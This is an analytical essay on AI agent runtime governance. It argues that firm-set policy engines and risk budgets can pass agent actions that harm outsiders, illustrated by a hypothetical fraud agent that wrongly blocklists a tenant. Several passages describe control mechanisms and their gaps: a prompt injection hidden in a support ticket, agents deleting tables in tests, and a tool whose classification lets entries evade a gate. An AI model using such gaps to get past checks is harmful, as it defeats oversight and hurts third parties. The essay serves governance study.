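# When corporate risk appetite and public safety diverge in agent governance

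## Agents, runtime policies and corporate risk appetite

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task, using tools such as databases and email. A company that uses agents can check each action they propose against its runtime policies, a set of rules that allow the action, hold it for a person to review, or block it. The company writes these rules, usually to limit its own losses, such as fines, lawsuits, data breaches and bad press. But an agent's mistakes can also hurt people who have never dealt with the company. Some of this harm costs the company nothing, and the rules may not cover it.

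In a hypothetical case, a payments company runs an agent that investigates fraud. The agent traces a run of stolen-card purchases to a delivery address and matches the address to a woman who moved in a month after the thief moved out. She has never held an account with the payments company or paid through it. The agent adds her name and date of birth to a blocklist that banks, lenders and insurers across the industry consult. The company's software checks the entry before it goes out and approves it because the agent has permission to write to the list, the fraud score is above the threshold the company chose, and the entry reveals no customer's private data. Some weeks later, the woman's bank closes her account and an insurer turns her down, and neither tells her why.

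The three main lists of this kind in the United Kingdom are those of Cifas, National Hunter and National SIRA, according to Chambers' *Blacklisted* (2022), a lawyers' guide. The guide adds that people normally discover a fraud marker against their name only after it has hurt them, for example when they are refused credit. A Cifas marker lasts six years. The harm can also spread from one firm to the next. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, awarded a customer of the bank TSB £500 because a marker the bank had placed on her had caused other accounts of hers to be closed.

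### Why checks before release are not enough

A language model on its own produces text on request, whereas an agent uses one to take actions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which typed and clicked on websites to order groceries or book flights with little human involvement. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, emphasize that an agent's language model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the work is under way.

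An agent usually involves two firms. The developer builds the model, and the deployer runs an agent built on that model and so chooses its task, tools and runtime policies. One firm can fill both roles. In the blocklist case, the payments company is the deployer, and the developer may never learn that the blocklist exists.

This division of labour is one reason why tests before release establish so little about how an agent will behave. The developer tests a model without knowing what a deployer will connect it to. The deployer can test the finished agent, but faces a difficulty that Kaptein and colleagues treat as basic: the agent may take a different route each time it does the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify. For example, the fraud agent may look up when the tenant moved in for one case and skip that step in a similar case the next day.

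The steps also interact. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but an email sent after the agent reads confidential records may be a leak, which inspecting either step alone would not reveal. Similarly, looking up an address does no damage, and neither does adding a fraudster to the blocklist on good evidence, but the agent can do harm if it lists someone because of an address it never checked further. Some agents can also write and run code, which gives them tools nobody tested, and some pass work to other agents. Testing can show how often an agent goes wrong over many trial cases, but it cannot show whether a particular blocklist entry is correct before the agent makes it.

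So deployers need checks at the moment an agent acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates access control, which determines what data a system may reach, from "action control", which applies when the system acts and determines what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A runtime policy is a rule for action control, and the policy engine is the software that applies such rules to each action an agent proposes. For example, a policy for the fraud agent might pause any blocklist entry based on a single match until an employee approves it.

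Somebody has to decide what counts as a violation and how many violations are too many. Kaptein and colleagues describe good governance as a balance between completing as many tasks as possible and the "legal, data-breach, reputational and other costs associated with running agents". Every cost named in that passage falls on the deployer. A firm could count third parties' losses among the "other costs", since the framework leaves each organisation to draw up its own list of risks. Whether it does so depends on what it is willing to risk and at whose expense.

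### Risk appetite, and who sets it

The standard name for that willingness is risk appetite. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) defines it as the amount of risk, on a broad level, that an organisation "is willing to accept in pursuit of value". The paper was commissioned by COSO, which is sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations and publishes widely used guidance on risk management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk appetite almost identically, as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. That wording appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which is identical to ISO's risk management vocabulary.

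The ISO definition depends on the meaning of "risk", which ISO defines as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. Under a strict reading, the wrongful listing of a stranger is a risk to the payments company only if it affects the company's objectives.

ISO's definitions allow an organisation to take outsiders into account. Its objectives can include health, safety and environmental goals. An "interested party" is anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it, which includes the woman on the blocklist, and a note to the definition of uncertainty ties objectives to the needs of all relevant interested parties. If the payments company made it an objective to list no innocent person, its risk appetite would apply to the risk of wrongly listing her. But the definitions do not require such an objective, and the organisation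 judges who is relevant. ISO also allows that an interested party may have a risk tolerance, meaning a readiness to bear the risk that remains after precautions, but it defines risk appetite only for the organisation.

Senior managers draft a firm's risk appetite, and the board of directors makes the final decision. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) gives the board the job of reviewing, challenging and concurring with management's proposal. Finance has stricter rules. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) mainly for the largest institutions. Under these principles, the board must approve a written statement of risk appetite, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn it into limits for each line of business. However, Rittenberg and Martens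 cite a 2011 survey in which fewer than half of respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating a risk appetite, so in some firms the engineer who sets a fraud threshold may be guessing at what the board would want.

The Financial Stability Board tells institutions to take into account the interests of customers, the duty to shareholders, and regulatory requirements. It also asks them to consider their reputation with policyholders, depositors, investors and customers. All of these people deal with the firm. Wider "stakeholders" appear in the definition of risk capacity, the most risk an institution could take on before it breached its obligations. They therefore count in setting that maximum, but hardly at all in choosing how much risk to take below it.

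British company law points in a similar direction. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to do what they honestly believe will best help the company succeed for the benefit of its members, who in an ordinary company are its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to employees, customers, suppliers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. The Act's official notes call this approach "enlightened shareholder value". Directors must therefore consider people on blocklists, but they would seem to meet the duty if they considered them and concluded in good faith that a stricter rule would cost the shareholders more than it brought them.

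None of this implies bad intent. Rittenberg and Martens say there is no "right" risk appetite, only choices with trade-offs, and for many risks that view is sensible. They describe a defence contractor that staked its survival on a new military vehicle. The board debated the gamble at length, and investors knew enough about it that the shares fell to historic lows. Shareholders who thought the risk was too high could sell. The woman on the blocklist also bears part of the payments company's risk, but she has no vote on it and no shares to sell.

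### Four groups who can be harmed

It helps to sort the possible victims by their relation to the deployer.

Most risk registers put risks to the firm first. If the fraud agent misses a thief, the payments company pays for the stolen goods. If the agent leaks card numbers, the company may pay a fine.

Second parties are those who trade with the firm, namely its customers, suppliers and investors. Here they include the cardholder whose details the thief used, the developer of the model, and the organisation that runs the blocklist. When they are unhappy, they can usually put pressure on the firm by leaving, renegotiating or suing for breach of contract.

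Third parties have no dealings with the firm, but its agent can harm them. The woman on the list is an identifiable third party, since the entry names her. She is a third party to the payments company but a second party to her own bank, so she will complain to the bank. The bank can reply that it relied on the list, and the payments company, which made the mistake, may never hear of her.

Finally, the public suffers diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that no single victim has reason or means to complain. Suppose the agent makes thousands of slightly careless entries. Lenders get more false alarms and start asking every applicant for one more document, so millions of honest people lose ten minutes each. Their combined loss may exceed the woman's, but nobody will hire a lawyer over ten minutes, and hardly anyone could trace the delay to a fraud agent at a payments company.

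An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The woman's closed account is an external cost. The fraud agent also produces external benefits: when it lists a real thief, other firms and their customers avoid losses, but the payments company earns nothing for this. Internalising a harm means making the party that causes it bear its cost, so that the party takes it into account when deciding. A court could do this by ordering the company to pay the woman for her losses, and a regulator could do it by fining the company the same amount and keeping the money. The fine would not compensate her, but it might well lead the company to make the next version of the fraud policy stricter.

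### A policy that works and still leaves someone out

If a firm sets a runtime policy according to its own risk appetite, and the policy engine applies it without error, does the policy stop actions whose harm to third parties and the public outweighs their benefits? If not, how far do lawsuits, insurance, reputation and compliance duties push the firm towards one that would stop them?

This problem is different from technical failure. Suppose the payments company requires two independent signs of fraud before any listing, and a bug lets the agent count the same sign twice. Or suppose, as in an example from Kaptein and colleagues, that an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket and the agent follows them and discloses account data. The firm did not want either result, and better engineering would help. In the blocklist case, the engine worked as its owner intended, so a more reliable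 engine would still have passed the entry. No rule required anyone to contact the woman or check when she moved in, because the company feared no loss from skipping those steps.

Kolt draws on the economics of delegation to ask whether agents will faithfully pursue the goals people set for them. The problem here is slightly different, because an agent can faithfully pursue the payments company's goals and still list the wrong woman.

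A real dispute resembles the hypothetical, though it involved no AI agent. In 2024 a man whom the Financial Ombudsman Service calls Mr H applied for an account with HSBC. The bank opened the account but soon closed it and lodged a Cifas marker against him, because he had left out an address that had an unpaid debt in his name. Mr H said that someone had stolen his phone and identity, and several other businesses had accepted this. HSBC had not asked him about the address, and argued that it did not have to for this type of marker. In late 2025 the ombudsman ordered the bank to remove the marker and pay £200, a modest sum partly because the identity thieves had probably caused most of his difficulties. HSBC had followed its approach as intended, and the ombudsman thought that following it so rigidly had led to the unfair result. The bank had not met Cifas's requirement of clear, relevant and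 rigorous evidence, a standard that HSBC did not write. As an applicant, Mr H was a second party, and he knew which bank to complain about.

Firms can also be more cautious than the public would want. Banks close accounts to guard against fraud and to satisfy money-laundering rules. Which?'s *Some banks wrongly closing customer accounts in more than three in 10*, a consumer group's analysis of ombudsman data, found that some banks had wrongly closed accounts in over three in ten of the disputes that reached the ombudsman. Which?'s *Locked out* reports that the ombudsman upholds 31 per cent of complaints about Cifas markers. Both figures cover only people who took their complaint to the ombudsman, so they do not show how often banks err overall.

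They do show why we need to say for whom an action is "cautious." Adding a doubtful name to a blocklist is cautious for a payments company that fears fraud losses, but reckless from the point of view of the person named. A company worried mainly about being sued by someone it had listed by mistake might instead reject nearly every entry its agent proposed, including those for real thieves, who would then move on to other firms' customers.

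## How a firm's risk budget becomes a rule for each action

To apply its risk appetite to a single blocklist entry, the payments company needs a score for the entry and a limit to compare it with. Kaptein and colleagues describe both mathematically. Their conceptual paper explains how a firm could govern its agents, but it reports no experiment and gives no evidence of how well the method works.

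### Scoring one action

An agent's execution path records the steps it has taken so far on a task, including each step's type of action, input and output. A step can be a call to a language model or to a tool such as a database, or a handover to another agent. The fraud agent might read the disputed purchases, look up the delivery address, find the name of the current resident, and use a language model to assess whether she probably placed the orders. It then proposes to add her name to the blocklist.

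The policy engine checks each proposed action against every policy before the agent carries it out. Kaptein and colleagues write each policy as a function, π(A, P, s*, Σ). A is the agent, including details such as its registered purpose and owner. P is the path so far, s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a record covering all the firm's agents, which shows, for example, which of them have read confidential data. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always return the same probability, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

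Ordinary access permissions usually depend only on who is acting and what type of action they propose. A policy that also considers the agent's earlier actions can block an email because of what the agent has already read.

The engine then combines the results of all the policies into one violation score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that the action complies with one policy. The product of the brackets is the chance that it complies with all of them, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that it violates at least one. Suppose a policy on data leaks returns 0.2 for the blocklist entry, a policy on overlong tasks returns 0.1, and the rest return 0. The score is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. If any policy returned 1, the score would be 1 regardless of the others.

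The product gives the right probability only if the policies are independent. When two policies each return 0.2 for the same reason, the formula gives 0.36, but the real chance of a violation is still 0.2. Large sets of policies can also make a firm too cautious. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.64, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions as an open problem, and they advise firms to log what a new policy would have done before letting it block actions.

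Finally, the engine compares the score with thresholds the firm has chosen, and passes, steers or blocks the action. Steering pauses the task while the engine gives the agent a hint, requests a person's approval or alerts someone. Blocking prevents the action and ends the task. If the payments company passes everything below 0.3, its agent adds the woman to the list.

### A budget for the whole fleet

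A firm could avoid all violations by blocking every task, but then its agents would be useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore give the firm this objective:

maximise E[Σu] subject to E[Σv_T] ≤ B

Here u is the value of a task, v_T is the violation score at the task's last step, and E means expected value. The sums cover every task of every agent the firm runs. B is the risk budget. A budget of 0.1 means the firm tolerates an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

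Fifty tasks that each ended with a score of 0.002 would use up that budget exactly. If fifty blocklist tasks each ended with a score of 0.28, the expected number of violations would be 14. The company would have to stop nearly all of the tasks, rewrite the policies that produced the scores, or adopt a much larger budget. Because only the last step counts, closing the case after submitting the entry would also lower the final score. Under the paper's example policies, it would be about 0.1, because closing a case sends no data outside the firm.

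This calculation reflects the firm's viewpoint because the firm decides what a completed task is worth, how large B should be, and which scores should trigger a pause or a block. Most importantly, it also writes the policies, so it decides what counts as a violation. An action that violates no policy uses none of the budget, however much damage it does to someone else.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a risk officer can calibrate B "against regulatory exposure", which could make B reflect harm to third parties. If a regulator fined companies for every false listing it discovered, the payments company would have a reason to write a policy against false listings. The policy's strictness would depend on the size of the fines and how often the regulator discovered such listings.

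The basic formula also counts every violation equally, so an agent with no registered owner counts as much as one that leaks a million card numbers. Kaptein and colleagues say in a footnote that attaching a cost to each kind of violation would be "trivial", and that they left costs out to keep the framework simple. They are right about the mathematics, but the firm would still have to choose whether the cost of a false listing included only its own loss or the woman's as well.

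### Whom the eight example policies protect

Kaptein and colleagues illustrate the framework with eight policies. The table applies them to the wrongful blocklist entry in a case where the company rated the most sensitive data the agent read at 2 out of 10 and the agent has taken 10 of its 100 allowed steps.

| Policy | When it raises the score | Whom it mainly protects | Score for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
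| Agent integrity | Someone has changed the agent since the firm registered it | The firm, against tampering | 0 |
| Purpose and documentation | The agent lacks a registered purpose, risk class or owner | The firm and its regulators | 0 |
| Personal-data check | The agent is about to use personal data without an earlier check | People whose data the firm handles | 0, because the check ran |
| Approval before external actions | A high-risk agent acts outside the firm with no human approval on its path | The firm, and potentially anyone the action affects | 0, if the company did not class the agent as high-risk or an employee approved |
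| Data exfiltration | The agent sends data out after reading sensitive data | The firm and the people in its records | 0.2 |
| Information barrier | The agent crosses between two sets of data that the firm must keep apart | Clients, and investors who might otherwise trade against insiders | 0 |
| Execution bounds | The task takes many steps | The firm, against runaway tasks | 0.1 |
| Time restriction | The agent runs outside its permitted hours | The firm | 0 |

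The result depends on those assumptions. If the company had rated its card records at 9, the data-exfiltration policy would have returned 0.9 and the engine would probably have stopped the entry. But the agent reads the same kind of records when it lists a real thief, so the engine would have stopped that entry too. None of the eight policies depends on whether the accusation is true, so an entry for a thief and an entry for an innocent tenant get the same score if they involve the same data and the same number of steps, and a stricter threshold blocks both.

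Some of these policies do protect people outside the firm. An information barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders helps investors who have no dealings with the bank. The personal-data check covers the woman too, since the agent uses her name and date of birth. But it protects her only from careless handling of her data, and her problem is that the company spread a false accusation.

The approval policy comes closest to helping her, because an employee who looked at the case might ask when she moved in. But the policy requires only that an approval took place, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a hurried reviewer with a lot of context to read may approve without really checking. Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, sells a policy engine based on the paper. Its standard approval rule accepts an approval from any earlier point in the task. Unless the company added a stricter rule,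 an employee's approval of a routine email at the start of the case could count as approval for the listing at the end, without the employee knowing.

The eight policies show what the framework can express, so it would be unfair to treat them as a complete set. The EU AI Act inspired some of them. When the paper appeared, the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. PolicyLayer, a vendor of agent controls, now says the main duties of deployers start in December 2027. The framework could also express the missing rule in the same form as the personal-data check, returning 1 if the agent proposes a blocklist entry and its path contains no check of when the resident moved in.

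Another explanation for the gap, besides self-interest, is that some protections are hard to write as rules. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) works through the case of an agent that buys supplies for a company. A list of approved vendors and a requirement for human approval above €5,000 both make good runtime rules, because the engine can check them before the purchase. A requirement that decisions be "fair and contestable" is too open-ended for such a check. This explains why no policy forbids unfair listings, but not why there is no tenancy check, which is as precise as a spending limit.

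Later designs place more emphasis on evidence. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) present an engine that validates specified types of evidence before it allows an action, and sends consequential actions to a person. They evaluated it on 60,000 labelled cases from five business domains. Such an engine could require proof of the tenancy date, but only if the company had listed that proof as required evidence.

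### Calibration and the boundary of the firm

The risk budget is an expected number of violations only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about 70 per cent of the actions a policy scores at 0.7 turn out to violate it. Kaptein and colleagues call producing such scores the central open problem. To solve it, firms would need a large set of past execution paths with the true violations marked, which they do not yet have. They would also need to agree on what counts as a violation.

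For now, the scores in Kyvvu's engine indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely it is. By default, the engine warns or blocks according to the most severe violation it finds, rather than multiplying probabilities. If it finds no violation, it allows the step. A firm could run this software without setting a budget in the paper's sense.

Better calibration would not by itself help the woman on the blocklist. The people marking old paths would look for breaches of the company's policies, and her listing breached none. To calibrate a policy against false listings, someone would have to check a sample of entries to find out who had committed the fraud. The company has little reason to collect this information, and it is more likely to hear about the thieves its agent missed than the people it wrongly listed.

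Darapaneni and colleagues describe a similar shortage of data. Their economic model of agent governance includes the cost an agent's actions impose on outsiders, but they say nobody has estimated the model's parameters. They want researchers to start by measuring the harm per unreviewed action and how far it spreads in a real deployment. They add that a full account would subtract the benefits to outsiders.

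Both models also assume a single organisation. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, the shared record Σ covers one firm's agents, and they say that extending it across firms would raise unanswered questions of trust, liability and information sharing. But a blocklist works by passing information between firms. When the woman's bank closes her account, nothing changes in the payments company's record, so every policy gives the same result as before the next time the company's agent proposes an entry based on a single address match.

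### Pricing each action against a reserve

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a different design, which borrows from insurance and gives the agent a reserve of risk units. Before the agent makes a payment, deletes a record or sends an email, the software estimates how much the action would add to the risk of loss. If the reserve covers this amount, the software deducts it and the action goes ahead. If not, the software substitutes a safer action or asks a person.

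Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the price, or toll, as a difference:

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

The safe default is a less committing version of the same action, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The contract specifies this default in advance so that the operator cannot choose a substitute that makes the toll look small. The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into one number, and the version Chen mainly uses gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Unlike a simple count of violations, ρ distinguishes a small loss from a ruinous one.

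Chen's tests suggest that the gate can enforce a limit. In one set, three language models worked on a real database, where a mistaken deletion carried a simulated loss of $700 or $1,350, depending on the task. With a reserve of 500 units, the gate prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500 units, enough to cover deleting a table, two of the models deleted it every time and the third did so in two of five runs. The gate's protection depends heavily on the size of the reserve and on how loss is defined.

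Neither paper specifies whose loss the toll must include, so the contract has to. Chen's intent is clearest in a simulation of a customer-service agent that handles refunds. The simulation charges the agent for wrongful refunds, fraud and compliance penalties, and also for refusing a legitimate request, since otherwise the safest agent would be one that refused everybody. Charging for refusals is sensible, but Chen describes this charge as a "customer-churn proxy", meaning that it stands for the business the firm loses when customers leave. It therefore doesn't measure the loss to a customer who is owed $300, is refused and stays anyway, or the harm to the woman on the blocklist, who was never a customer.

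In one respect, Chen's design is more careful with outsiders than the eight example policies. It sorts actions into seven classes, and any action that binds a third party outside the software's control goes into the class with the strictest safe default. That default hands the decision to a person. Chen's examples of this class include filing a compliance report, which is similar to filing a blocklist entry. If the reserve were too small to cover the entry, an employee would see the entry.

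But the class depends on how the company describes the tool. Suppose the agent writes to a table in the company's own database, and another program copies that table to the industry blocklist every night. The software could then treat the entry as a new row that overwrites nothing. Chen's contract approves such additions in advance at a toll of zero, so the entry would go through even if the reserve were empty.

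Small actions can escape the budget for a similar reason. Chen found that a $500 refund needed 675 units, more than the reserve of 500, while ten $50 coupons needed none because each was below the cap for small payments. A revised contract closed the gap by adding up payments to the same customer, but that would not catch harm spread across many people.

Chen's method guarantees that, with high probability, the tolls of the actions taken stay within the initial reserve. Chen calls this reserve accounting, "not a welfare theorem", and does not claim that the method serves the public. A contract could count the woman's losses, and the same calculation would then include them in the tolls.

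*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes harm to outsiders in an economic model of security breaches. It multiplies the firm's expected loss by 1 + e, where e represents the additional damage to others. This works for breaches, which usually hurt the firm as well, but it would not work for the blocklist entry, because if the firm loses nothing, the product is zero for any value of e.

### What vendors tell firms to do

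OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) asks the executives who run corporate security to rank their agents by "blast radius", the harm an agent could still do after the firm's controls have worked. It also asks them to identify which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards, and to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

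A security chief who followed this advice might well catch the problem with the fraud agent, because a blocklist entry changes a record outside the company and the company would struggle to detect a mistake. OpenAI's definition does not restrict harm to what the firm itself suffers, but the guide's examples mostly concern the firm's money, data, software and contracts. In one, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a subscription about to lapse. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but OpenAI argues that the agent should stop because its task did not include making new commitments for the company. Checking an action against the agent's task is a good way to test whether the company authorised it, but the fraud agent would pass that test because its job is to list suspected fraudsters.

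The defaults in policy software also matter, because firms in a hurry may leave them unchanged. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, sets the default action to "allow" when no rule matches, but requires the engine to deny the action if the engine itself fails. Unless the firm changes the default, an agent can therefore take a harmful action that nobody thought to write a rule about. Kyvvu's engine allows every step by default if it cannot load any policies. In their own paper, Kaptein and colleagues call blocking the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees, and Kyvvu offers it as a setting.

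Most of the ready-made controls concern access, approvals, data and volume. Microsoft's standard check determines whether the action needs human approval, whether the agent may use the tool, whether the request contains forbidden text, and whether the agent has made too many calls. Kyvvu's documentation lists 26 built-in rules, none of which tests whether a statement about a person is true. Two could still help. One requires an earlier step of a given type, which the company could use to insist on some form of checking. The other limits how often an agent takes a type of action across all its tasks, so careless entries would at least accumulate more slowly.

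Firms can go further. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* covers agent identities, access permissions and screening for data leaks, and lets a firm write constraints on tool use in ordinary language. The payments company could write "do not list anyone who moved in after the purchases". Researchers have also listed harms that extend beyond the deployer. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, includes damage to an individual's reputation or social relationships, and harm to society, such as the spread of misinformation. The woman's case clearly fits the first category.

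### What surveys show about firms' own policies

There seems to be no published survey or audit of the runtime policies firms write. Existing surveys cover whether firms have controls and how often agents cause trouble. About 80 per cent of the organisations Deloitte surveyed for its 2026 report on AI in business lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

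Executives may also overestimate their controls. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, of 919 executives and practitioners. In it, 82 per cent of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, yet 88 per cent of respondents reported security incidents involving agents in the previous year, and only 21 per cent could see what their agents were doing as they ran. Vendors of security products have an interest in alarming figures, so readers should treat the exact percentages with some caution.

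The wording of the question matters more here, because an "unauthorised" action is one the firm did not permit. The payments company permitted the blocklist entry, so an executive there could truthfully report that its policies had worked. Kaptein and colleagues cite a KPMG survey in which 75 per cent of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. Compliance can protect third parties when the law does, but the figure does not show whether any firm has a rule about the accuracy of its agents' reports about strangers.

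The evidence about real policies is therefore indirect, and comes from published examples, product defaults and vendors' advice. Firms may have written better rules in private. For instance, a payments company that used Cifas would have to meet Cifas's standard of evidence, and might have built that standard into its policy engine.

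## When the firm's expected loss is smaller than the harm

Firms rarely publish their runtime policies, but economic theory predicts that a firm that writes them to limit its own losses will tend to take too little care over a harm if it expects to pay for only part of it. That share depends on whether anyone traces the harm to the firm, whether the firm then has to pay, whether it has the money, and how long payment takes.

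### What the firm expects to pay

The economist Arthur Pigou described the underlying problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Sparks from railway engines sometimes burned the woods beside the track. If the railway paid the owners nothing, the damage did not appear in its accounts, so it had no financial reason to prevent the fires. Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders, so that the harm would show up in the accounts of those who caused it.

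A firm may expect to pay less in lawsuits than the harm it does, because its victims may never sue or it may be unable to pay them in full. These are two of the four factors that Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified as determining whether lawsuits or safety rules work better. The other two are administrative costs and whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk.

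Adding the delay before payment and the damage to the firm's reputation gives a formula for its expected loss:

F = q × [k × min(H, A) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ + R]

H is the harm to outsiders, q is the chance that someone traces it to the firm, and k is the chance that the firm then has to pay for it. A is the firm's assets, the most it could pay, so min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and those assets. Dividing by (1 + r)ⁿ converts a payment due in n years to its value today at an interest rate of r. R is the reputational penalty, the fall in the firm's value beyond any fines and compensation. F is the loss the firm counts, so H − F is the gap between the harm and that loss.

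Suppose a false blocklist entry costs its victim $2,000, one victim in ten traces the mistake to the payments company, and one in five of those wins full compensation. If payment is prompt and nobody else hears of the case, the company's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $40 per false entry, or 2 per cent of the harm.

The limit on assets matters most for very large harms. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a firm with $30,000 has no more to lose from an accident that does $100,000 of damage than from one that does $30,000. The right amount of care minimises x + p(x)H, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and H is the harm. A firm that has to pay for every accident but whose assets, A, are less than H will instead minimise x + p(x)A, provided it cares only about its average profit. It may also take on work it should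 leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, a firm might write lax policies for a useful agent, or give an agent a task too dangerous to automate at all.

A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes may spend too much on precautions rather than too little. Money spent on precautions is money that victims can no longer collect after an accident, so they effectively bear some of the cost. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this overspending can happen when precautions make accidents less likely, but never when they only make accidents less severe.

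Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes separating two problems that economists used to treat as one, firms that escape detection and firms that cannot pay. The distinction is useful for agents. A low chance of detection reduces what a firm expects to pay for every harm, however small. A large bank could afford $2,000 for one false listing, but it may ignore the risk because the victim will probably never find out who listed her. For a start-up with $5 million in assets, the inability to pay could matter more. If its agent wrongly listed 50,000 people, the harm would be $100 million, and the start-up could pay for only a twentieth of it.

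Pommey (2026) shows that it also matters how a regulator divides a penalty among the parties responsible for an accident when one of them might be unable to pay. Otherwise, a standard result in economics is that the division makes no difference, since the parties can adjust for it in their contracts. If the payments company bought its fraud agent from a start-up with few assets, fining the start-up might do little to make the agent safer.

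### When the gap closes

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that the people involved could solve such problems themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law made clear who had which rights. The woman would pay up to $2,000 to stay off the blocklist. If the company would gain at most $200 by adding her, she could pay it to leave her off. She would also stay off the list if the law gave her the right not to be listed, because the company would not offer enough to buy that right from her.

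In practice, the tenant does not know that the agent is about to list her, and the company cannot negotiate with everyone whose address it looks up. Coase also warns anyone who wants stricter rules that preventing one harm usually causes another. A rule that protects innocent tenants from false listings will also protect some thieves, so we have to ask which harm is worse.

Without bargaining, the gap closes if victims always find out who harmed them, courts always award full compensation, and the firm is able to pay and pays promptly or with full interest. Larger penalties could make up for a low chance of paying. If the company pays for only one false listing in 50, charging it $100,000 for each one it pays for would raise its expected loss to $2,000 per false listing. A $2,000 tax on every false listing would have the same effect, but the tax authority would need to know which listings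 were false.

Regulators can require precautions before any harm occurs, but they often know less about the risks than firms do. Shavell (1984) therefore concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining regulation with liability is generally better for society. A government can also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may shut out some firms with few assets whose work would be worthwhile.

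Even a large gap between a firm's expected loss and the harm does not always change what the firm does. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

Suppose that checking when a resident moved in costs $5 per case and reduces the share of false entries from 20 to 15 per cent. On average, the check prevents 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 of harm, so Hand's test requires it. But if the company expects to pay only $40 per false entry, the check saves it just 0.05 × $40 = $2, and the company will skip it. If the check cost $1, the company would run it to save itself money, and the woman would benefit even though the company still ignored 98 per cent of her loss.

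The $2 saving assumes strict liability, under which the company is liable for every false entry, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it failed to take proper care. Without the check, it would expect to pay 0.20 × $40 = $8 per case in damages, and with the check it would pay none. The check costs $5, so the company would run it. This is why Shavell found that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability. The argument works only if courts treat the check as part of proper care and can find out whether the company ran it.

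### The threshold for adding a name

The same approach shows how sure of fraud the company would need to be before it listed someone. Suppose that leaving a real thief off the list costs the company $200, because the thief comes back. A false listing still costs its victim $2,000, of which the company expects to pay $40. All these figures are invented. If p is the probability that the person committed fraud, listing pays the company when

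200p > 40(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 40/240, or about 17 per cent. If the company counted the victim's whole loss, it would list someone only when

200p > 2,000(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 2,000/2,200, or about 91 per cent. The $40 does not appear in this calculation because paying it moves money from the company to the victim without changing the total loss.

The two thresholds lead to the same decision when the evidence is very weak or very strong, but to different decisions when the chance that someone is a thief is between 17 and 91 per cent. If 100 people each have a 50 per cent chance of being a thief, listing them all would save the company about $10,000 in fraud and cost it about $2,000 in compensation, a net gain of $8,000. The 50 or so innocent people on the list would lose about $100,000 between them before any compensation.

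The table shows how the thresholds move when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Company's threshold | Threshold counting outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 17% | 91% |
| A missed thief costs the company $1,000 | 4% | 67% |
| A false listing costs the victim $10,000, and the company still expects to pay 2% of it | 50% | 98% |
| The company expects to pay $400 per false listing | 67% | 91% |
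| The company expects to pay $2,000 per false listing | 91% | 91% |
| The company expects to pay $4,000 per false listing | 95% | 91% |
| Each correct listing also saves other firms $800 | 17% | 67% |

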